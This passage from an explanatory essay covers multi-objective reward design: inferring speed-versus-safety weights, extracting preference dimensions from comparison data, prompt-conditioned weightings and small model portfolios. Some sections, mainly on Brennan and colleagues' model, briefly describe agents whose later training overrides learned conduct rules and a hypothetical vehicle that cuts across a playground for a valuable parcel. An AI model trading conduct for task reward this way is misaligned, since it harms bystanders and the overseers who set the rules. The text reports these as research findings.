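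The ambiguity is often harmless because every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same decision. Any weight between 0.6 and 0.75 ranks A above C, D and E, so an inspector who only wanted to predict that choice would not need to narrow the range further. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of evidence are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an inspector might know that a manager prefers a delivery to staying parked, and staying parked to a crash, but still not know what crash rate the manager would accept.

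### A trade-off inferred from speed limits

Public decisions can also reveal an exchange rate between speed and safety. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit from 55 to 65 miles per hour on rural interstates, but not on urban ones. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) reasoned that states that raised the limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. The value of the time saved per death is therefore an upper limit on how much those states would have paid to prevent a death.

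To separate the effect of the new speed limit from other changes, such as safer cars, Ashenfelter and Greenstone compared roads with the new limit to similar roads where the limit stayed the same. Speeds rose by about 3.5%, or 2 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In their journal version (2004), the rise in speed is about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour.

The 2002 estimates cover the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data. Drivers there saved about 125,000 hours, or about 14 years, for each life lost. Ashenfelter gave the totals as 45 million hours and 360 lives in The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002). At the average hourly wage, the time saved was worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 prices, with a sampling error of perhaps a third of that.

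This figure is only an upper bound, just as choosing A over D showed only that w was above 0.6. States that kept the old speed limit provide evidence for a lower bound. Ashenfelter and Greenstone built a model that used differences between states to estimate the value itself. Its estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

The economist John Quiggin objected that the result seemed low. His *More research on speeding and road deaths* (2004) gives the range as $1.2 million to $3.2 million. Most estimates of what people would pay to reduce risks to life are higher, whether they come from surveys, extra pay for dangerous jobs or the cost of accepted medical treatments. The US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million is also much higher, since $1.54 million in 1997 was worth only about $2.5 million by then.

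Those other estimates also have problems. Omitted variables and publication bias are both in the subtitle of Ashenfelter and Greenstone's follow-up paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*. Variables may be omitted when, for example, dangerous jobs are also dirty or remote, and part of the extra pay may be for those conditions.

More fundamentally, the method assumes states knew what they were choosing. If officials expected fatality rates to rise by 10% instead of 35%, they thought they were saving 3.5 times as many hours per death, and the upper limit would be about $5.4 million. The result also depends on the value of an hour. If drivers valued their time at half the average wage, the original limit would fall to $0.77 million.

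The inspector would face the same two problems with a manager's choice of trip A. The manager may have misjudged how dangerous the trip was, or chosen it because of something neither score measures, such as a low battery.

### Only the verdicts

Recovery is hardest when only verdicts are available, without scores, because the inspector must discover the objectives as well as their weights. Any two options differ in many ways, and a choice does not show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People use common sense to infer that the student liked the small classes, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

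A learner could recover more if people gave more informative answers when comparing two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner could recover if people could also call the options equally good, or incomparable because each is better in some way. In the paper's model, people call options incomparable more often when the objectives conflict more strongly.

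With w at 0.7, trip A gains 2.1 points over trip C from speed and loses 0.9 from safety. How often people prefer A depends on the sum of 2.1 and −0.9, which is 1.2. How often they call the trips incomparable depends on the distance between those two numbers, which is 3.0. Someone who knew both the sum and the distance could work out the two numbers, but not which one came from speed.

In practice, the learner doesn't know how readily people call options incomparable, so the distance has no fixed scale. If it were 6.0 instead of 3.0, the parts would be 3.6 and −2.4, which add up to the same known total and fit the answers equally well. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, unlimited answers leave only this scale and the labels undetermined. With three or more objectives, infinitely many other sets of parts also fit the answers and add up to the known total.

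### Finding dimensions in existing verdicts

Most preference datasets record only which of two answers won each comparison. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to extract several dimensions of preference from about 550,000 such comparisons. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers (2,048 in the smaller model they used). For each comparison, they subtracted the loser's list from the winner's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction can serve as a separate reward model.

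They tested the first 100 directions on comparisons labeled for particular qualities. The table shows, for the smaller model, how often an ordinary reward model and the best of the 100 directions picked the right answer.

| Quality | Ordinary reward model | Best direction | Number of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
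| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% | 0 and 8 |

Picking the best of 100 directions after seeing the results inflates these figures. But if all 100 were no better than chance, the best would typically score only about 65% on 80 comparisons, so luck does not explain the result for humour. The directions still match the labels only loosely. Direction 9 is best for both humour and user-friendliness, direction 12 is best for two other qualities, and no single direction does better on safety than the ordinary model.

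The researchers also combined the directions, using five labelled examples of each quality to set the weights. With the smaller model, this raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%, but combining 100 random directions in the same way gave 84.8%. With a larger model, average accuracy was 84.4% for the ordinary reward model, 93.1% for the extracted directions and 87.5% for the better of two sets of random directions. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having many directions and a few labels, even if the directions are random.

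The directions that principal component analysis finds show how the answers differ, but labelled examples are needed to show which differences people like. If every annotator had given the opposite verdict, all the differences would change sign, and the analysis would find exactly the same directions. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each individual direction meant.

### Describing the dimensions in words

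Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, treat these two questions separately. They first look for ways the paired answers differ, such as using emojis or refusing a request, and then estimate how each difference affects an answer's chance of being preferred. Their method represents each pair by about four features out of 32, and a language model describes each feature in words. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

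The descriptions partly match what annotators say. In one dataset, some annotators had written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The judge was therefore fairly lenient, but the gap is large. The features also achieved about 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting verdicts.

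On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, answers that refused the request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, with length held constant. In Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Combining the two datasets would mix opposite preferences about refusals.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents a method that compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their later method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

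Written descriptions also let people correct the model's conclusions about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing between options and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. About 450 people made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 made 20 choices between films. Predicting choices from the named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy on unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

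Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could keep or remove each inference. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no reliable difference for films. The film group still preferred the summaries of their tastes that used their corrections. People can therefore prefer one description of their tastes over another even when it predicts their choices no better.

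### What a recovered weight leaves open

Suppose the inspector establishes that w was 0.7. A manager may have chosen this weight after careful thought. An engineer may have changed the scale of the safety score and forgotten to adjust the weight, or raised the weight on speed because the vehicle would not leave the depot. The rewards, scores and vehicle's behaviour would be the same in all three cases, so the inspector could tell them apart only from a record of the decision or the memory of someone involved.

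Movva and colleagues found a similar gap between a preference and its reason. In one dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. After reading the examples, the researchers thought sustainability was more likely to be irrelevant to the questions than unimportant to the annotators, 75% of whom placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these verdicts might still mark down answers that emphasise sustainability where it is relevant.

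An accurately recovered preference may also be one that a developer should not follow. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals LMArena users voted against were correct refusals of harmful requests. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer. The researchers had to apply their own standard of safety to decide which votes were wrong, because the votes recorded only what users had chosen.

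The people who bear the risk may not have chosen it. In its account of the speed-limit study, Princeton University says the figure is not meant for valuing any individual's life, and quotes Ashenfelter as saying that society puts a value on lives "all the time". But state governments chose the speed limits, and the people who died on the faster roads may have wanted different ones. Likewise, the inspector can learn from a w of 0.7 how speed was weighed against safety in the vehicle's reward, but would have to ask pedestrians what they would accept.

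## Keeping the objectives separate until later

The inspector would have had far less to work out if the delivery company had stored each trip's speed and safety scores separately. The company could also have waited until the vehicle had learned to drive before choosing an exchange rate between the two.

Stored scores let the company recalculate old rewards when w changes, but they don't change how the vehicle drives. Suppose the vehicle happened to learn trip B while w was 0.5. When the company raises w to 0.7, trip A becomes the best trip, but the vehicle still has to learn it. To change the vehicle's driving immediately, the company must already have a policy for trip A.

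### Learning a set of policies

Multi-policy learning produces several policies and lets people choose between them afterwards. Hayes and colleagues divide the work into five steps.

1. The designers collect what they already know about the users' preferences, such as whether a weighted sum can express them.
2. They decide what kinds of policy are acceptable, including whether a policy may choose at random.
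3. They work out which set of policies would satisfy every preference that users might turn out to have. Researchers call this a coverage set.
4. They choose an algorithm that can find the set.
5. They design a way for people to choose from it.

For weighted sums, some algorithms repeat ordinary training with different weights. Suppose A, B and C are the only trips the vehicle can make. Training with w at 0 finds trip B, and training with w at 1 finds trip A. Each earns 9 at the weight used to find it. Both earn 6 when w is 0.5, so the designers train there too, and find no trip that earns more.

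They can now stop. Each trip's reward changes along a straight line as w changes, so the best reward at any weight is never higher than a straight line drawn between the best rewards at two other weights. A w of 0.7 lies 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives

best reward at 0.7 ≤ 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

Trip A already earns 7.2, so training at 0.7 could not find anything better. The same argument applies to every other weight between 0.5 and 1, and trip B is best at every weight below 0.5. Two policies are therefore enough for all weights. When the company moves w from 0.5 to 0.7, it switches the vehicle to the policy for A without retraining.

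This set leaves out trip C, which never earns more than both A and B. But a manager who sees the outcomes might ask for the fastest driving that scores at least 5 for safety on every trip. That is trip C, and the company would have no policy for it. If users might want a limit like this or another rule that isn't a weighted sum, and the vehicle isn't allowed to choose at random, the designers need to keep every Pareto-optimal policy. They have to settle this before they pick an algorithm.

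When the objectives are kept separate, people can choose a policy by looking at outcomes instead of guessing which weights would produce them. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a local council or government could choose the policy for a reservoir after reaching a collective decision. If there are too many policies to show, a program can ask users to compare a few and use their answers to narrow down the rest.

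In what Hayes and colleagues call the review-and-adjust scenario, users review their choice of policy before it goes into use and can switch to another if they have changed their minds. If they find that an objective is missing, the designers add it and the agent learns a new set of policies.

The agent can also start the review. *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that observes the user's reaction to each of its actions. If the user seems displeased, the system apologises, updates its estimate of what the user wants and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate.

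Switching can still be expensive. Hayes and colleagues point out that a government that changes its plan for buying military equipment may have to pay to close production lines, open others and retrain personnel.

The scores also have to stay separate until someone chooses, which rules out methods such as GDPO that add them together again before the model learns.

### Language models that take the weights as input

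Training a separate language model for every weighting would cost too much, so several groups train a single model with the weights given in its prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weights in plain English, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, they sample a weighting, put it in the prompt and reward the answer using the same weights. A user can later ask for a different balance by changing the percentages.

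The weightings used in training affect how well this works. Lee and colleagues found that sampling mostly balanced weightings was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it gave the model only a narrow range of trade-offs, until they sampled more extreme weightings. Their method therefore keeps shifting training towards the weightings for which the model currently gets the least reward. It achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of their tests and took 8.95 hours of processor time, about a tenth of what separate models needed.

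But a low reward does not always mean the model needs more practice. A delivery vehicle that always makes the best available trip earns 9 when w is 0 or 1, but only 6 when w is 0.5. A method that trains most where rewards are low would concentrate on 0.5, even though the vehicle cannot improve there.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, measured how closely behaviour follows the requested weights. They trained a model on 11 weightings, from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other in steps of 0.1. They then ranked the weightings by the requested balance and by the balance of rewards the model earned, and compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

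| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' single model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single model given target rewards in its prompt | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Blend of one model per objective | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Separate models for five weightings | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect rank correlation shows that a higher weight on humour always moved the balance towards humour, but not by how much. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 might change far less than raising it from 0.6 to 0.7. The model's answers also showed no obvious loss of quality at weightings that were not used in training. Reward models scored all the answers, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice the differences.

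The method of He and colleagues also changes what a weight means. In a weighted sum, a weight sets an exchange rate between objectives. Their method still maximises the weighted sum, but it also penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights. A request for 0.8 humour therefore becomes partly a target of 0.8 on the humour reward model's scale, so rescaling that reward would change the amount of humour that the same request represents. The penalty helps to prevent the extreme behaviour that weighted sums often produce.

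*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to choose the weights for each prompt. The network learns partly from the reward models' scores for the main model's own answers, and the higher an answer scores on an objective, the larger the target weight for that objective. However, no person has chosen these weights, and they depend on the scales of the reward models.

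### Small portfolios of models

A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might ask for weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still dislike the result. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a small portfolio of models that people can try and compare. For any weights a user has, at least one model in the portfolio should earn close to the highest possible reward under those weights.

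Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weightings. It obtains a model for one of them, then uses bounds like the one for w = 0.7 above to check which other weightings that model is good enough for. It obtains another model only where it cannot confirm this. Finally, it removes redundant models from the portfolio.

In an experiment with four objectives, the grid contained 14,911 weightings. PALM trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. With two objectives, it trained six to 13 models and kept three. PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best possible rewards than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced weights, although PALM trained more models to find them.

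Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the portfolio:

number of models ≤ d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

Here d is the number of objectives, and μ and α set how far a model may fall short of the best reward, in relative and absolute terms. With two objectives, μ at 0.1 and α at 0.01, the limit is about 557 models. The proof guarantees coverage, but the evidence that three to six models are enough comes from experiments. The guarantee applies only to weighted sums, so a portfolio could leave out an option like trip C.

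Evenly spaced weights can add a redundant model to the portfolio. For the question "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", a model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one with all its weight on the second objective. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a clearly different answer.

### When the right trade-off depends on the situation

Even when people can choose from a menu of weights, the same formula applies to every situation until somebody changes it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a fixed formula with a rule that learns a separate trade-off for each situation.

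In their model, an agent must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. Many copies of the agent face the same situation, and people then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear. Suppose people reward the task 80% of the time. If every copy always chose the task, they would all disappear the first time people rewarded the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, which matches how often people reward each.

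The fixed linear rule sets the probability of choosing the task at

1 / (1 + e^−(a × task stakes − b × conduct stakes))

where a and b are fixed weights. If a is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as the task stakes rise, even if people never reward the task in that situation. A delivery vehicle that followed such a rule would eventually cut across a playground if the parcel was valuable enough. Setting a to zero prevents this, but the agent then chooses the task at most half the time, even where people almost always want it to.

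Brennan and colleagues illustrate the problem with 144 situations, in 60 of which people never reward the task. The best-fitting weights are 2.18 for a, which multiplies the task stakes, and 2.98 for b, which multiplies the conduct stakes. Situations with conduct stakes of 2.5 are among those 60, yet the formula gives a probability of choosing the task of about 0.5% when the task stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3 and more than 99% when they are 6.

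The learned rule counts how often people have rewarded the task in each situation. If they have done so k times out of n, the simplest version chooses the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

After 139 encounters in which people never rewarded the task, this is 1/141, or about 0.7%, and the stakes make no difference. With more experience, the rule comes to match the rewards in every situation. In the simulation, it needed about nine encounters with each situation to do better overall than the best fixed rule.

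This result supports learning the trade-off for each situation more than it supports keeping the objectives separate. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent can follow the learned rule using a single score for each action, as long as experience can change that score in each situation.

Later training can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose people have always rewarded the agent for following the rule of conduct in some situation, and developers then train it in a test environment that rewards only the task. An evaluator checks the action of one copy of the agent at each encounter.

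| Earlier encounters with people | Task-only encounters until at least half the copies choose the task | Task-only encounters until the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

With a hundred times as much experience with people, the agent takes a hundred times as long to reverse its preference, but only about nine times as long to commit its first violation. An agent that gives recent events more weight is easier to change. If each new reward moves its probability of choosing the rewarded action a tenth of the way towards certainty, seven task-only encounters are enough to reverse its preference, however much earlier experience it has.

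Small neural networks behaved similarly. Some learned to predict which action people would reward and kept training on their whole history. After 21 task-only encounters per situation, these networks chose the task in about 12% of the cases where people never rewarded it. Similar networks that trained only on the newest observation did so in over 97% of such cases after three or four encounters.

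Brennan and colleagues note that matching the rewards is best in their model because every copy faces the same outcome and only rewarded copies survive. If each copy faced its own outcome, always choosing the more frequently rewarded action would be better. They also caution that other single-number rewards may not share the faults of their fixed rule, and that the learned rule needs enough experience in every situation.

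The agent cannot ask for clarification or manipulate the people who evaluate it. It learns whatever the environment rewards, and those rewards may be wrong or leave out some people's preferences. The results for small networks do not show that language models behave this way, and the paper proposes an experiment to test whether they do.

### What separation costs

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, argue for separate rewards but accept that these usually require more computing, especially with many objectives. If designers consider weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Methods such as PALM can skip most of these weightings. Even so, most research still deals with only two to four objectives, according to *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, while one widely used theory of human values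 has ten.

The company also has to store, test and maintain every policy it offers. If a safety inspection takes a month, five policies need five months of inspection, even if they were quick to train.

Each objective also needs its own data. Annotators may have to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as they did for Safe RLHF, instead of giving a single verdict. *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* calls the shortage of suitable data a significant obstacle. It praises PRISM, a dataset in which participants rated answers on several qualities and said how much each quality mattered to them. But PRISM is entirely in English, and its participants were online workers.

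People still have to choose the objectives before training. If the company never scored noise, it can't give noise a weight later, and residents who complain about it will have to wait for new training.

Someone still has to choose a policy. *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests consultation or a vote, but warns that both take time and that voting has problems, such as the circular majority among the three managers. The choice may also fall to whoever controls the settings, such as the customer who ordered the parcel.

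### Sums inside a single score

Keeping speed and safety separate does not remove every hidden exchange rate, because the safety score may itself be a sum. Suppose the company starts each trip at 10 and deducts 1 point for a near miss, 3 for a collision with an object and 6 for injuring a bystander. Trip A's safety score of 3 could then mean any of these:

- seven near misses
- two collisions and one near miss
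- one injured bystander and one near miss

The vector reward is (9, 3) in all three cases. Someone has decided that avoiding six near misses makes up for injuring a person, and no later choice of w can change that. Every policy in a portfolio trained on these scores would have the same exchange rate built in.

The company could split safety into three objectives, but each would still combine different considerations into one score. Scoring harm to bystanders, for example, means weighing a bruise against a broken leg, and a small risk to many people against a large risk to one. Each split also adds labels and weightings, so the company has to stop splitting at some point.

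Designers can review an agent's results to decide which objectives to split. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic, with pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, which the city-wide score had hidden. The designers then split the objective into overall pollution and pollution near sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. They need separate scores only for differences that would change what people choose, not for every street.

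In reply to a reader, Vamplew and colleagues gave three reasons for splitting a reward into several channels. The agent can adapt faster, a single reward covering everything is hard to specify, and an agent may struggle to learn the best trade-off from a single reward. They accept that their method also combines the scores into one number, but it does so inside the agent, after the agent has learned about each objective.

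Their article also argues for keeping objectives separate because people can review a trade-off they can see, and this argument holds despite the problem of hidden sums. Just as the owner of the broken vase could dispute the robot's estimate of the risk to the dog, residents could dispute the deductions in the company's safety score if the company published them. Most people would object to a rule that counts one injured bystander the same as six near misses, but they cannot object to it if they see only a score of 3.
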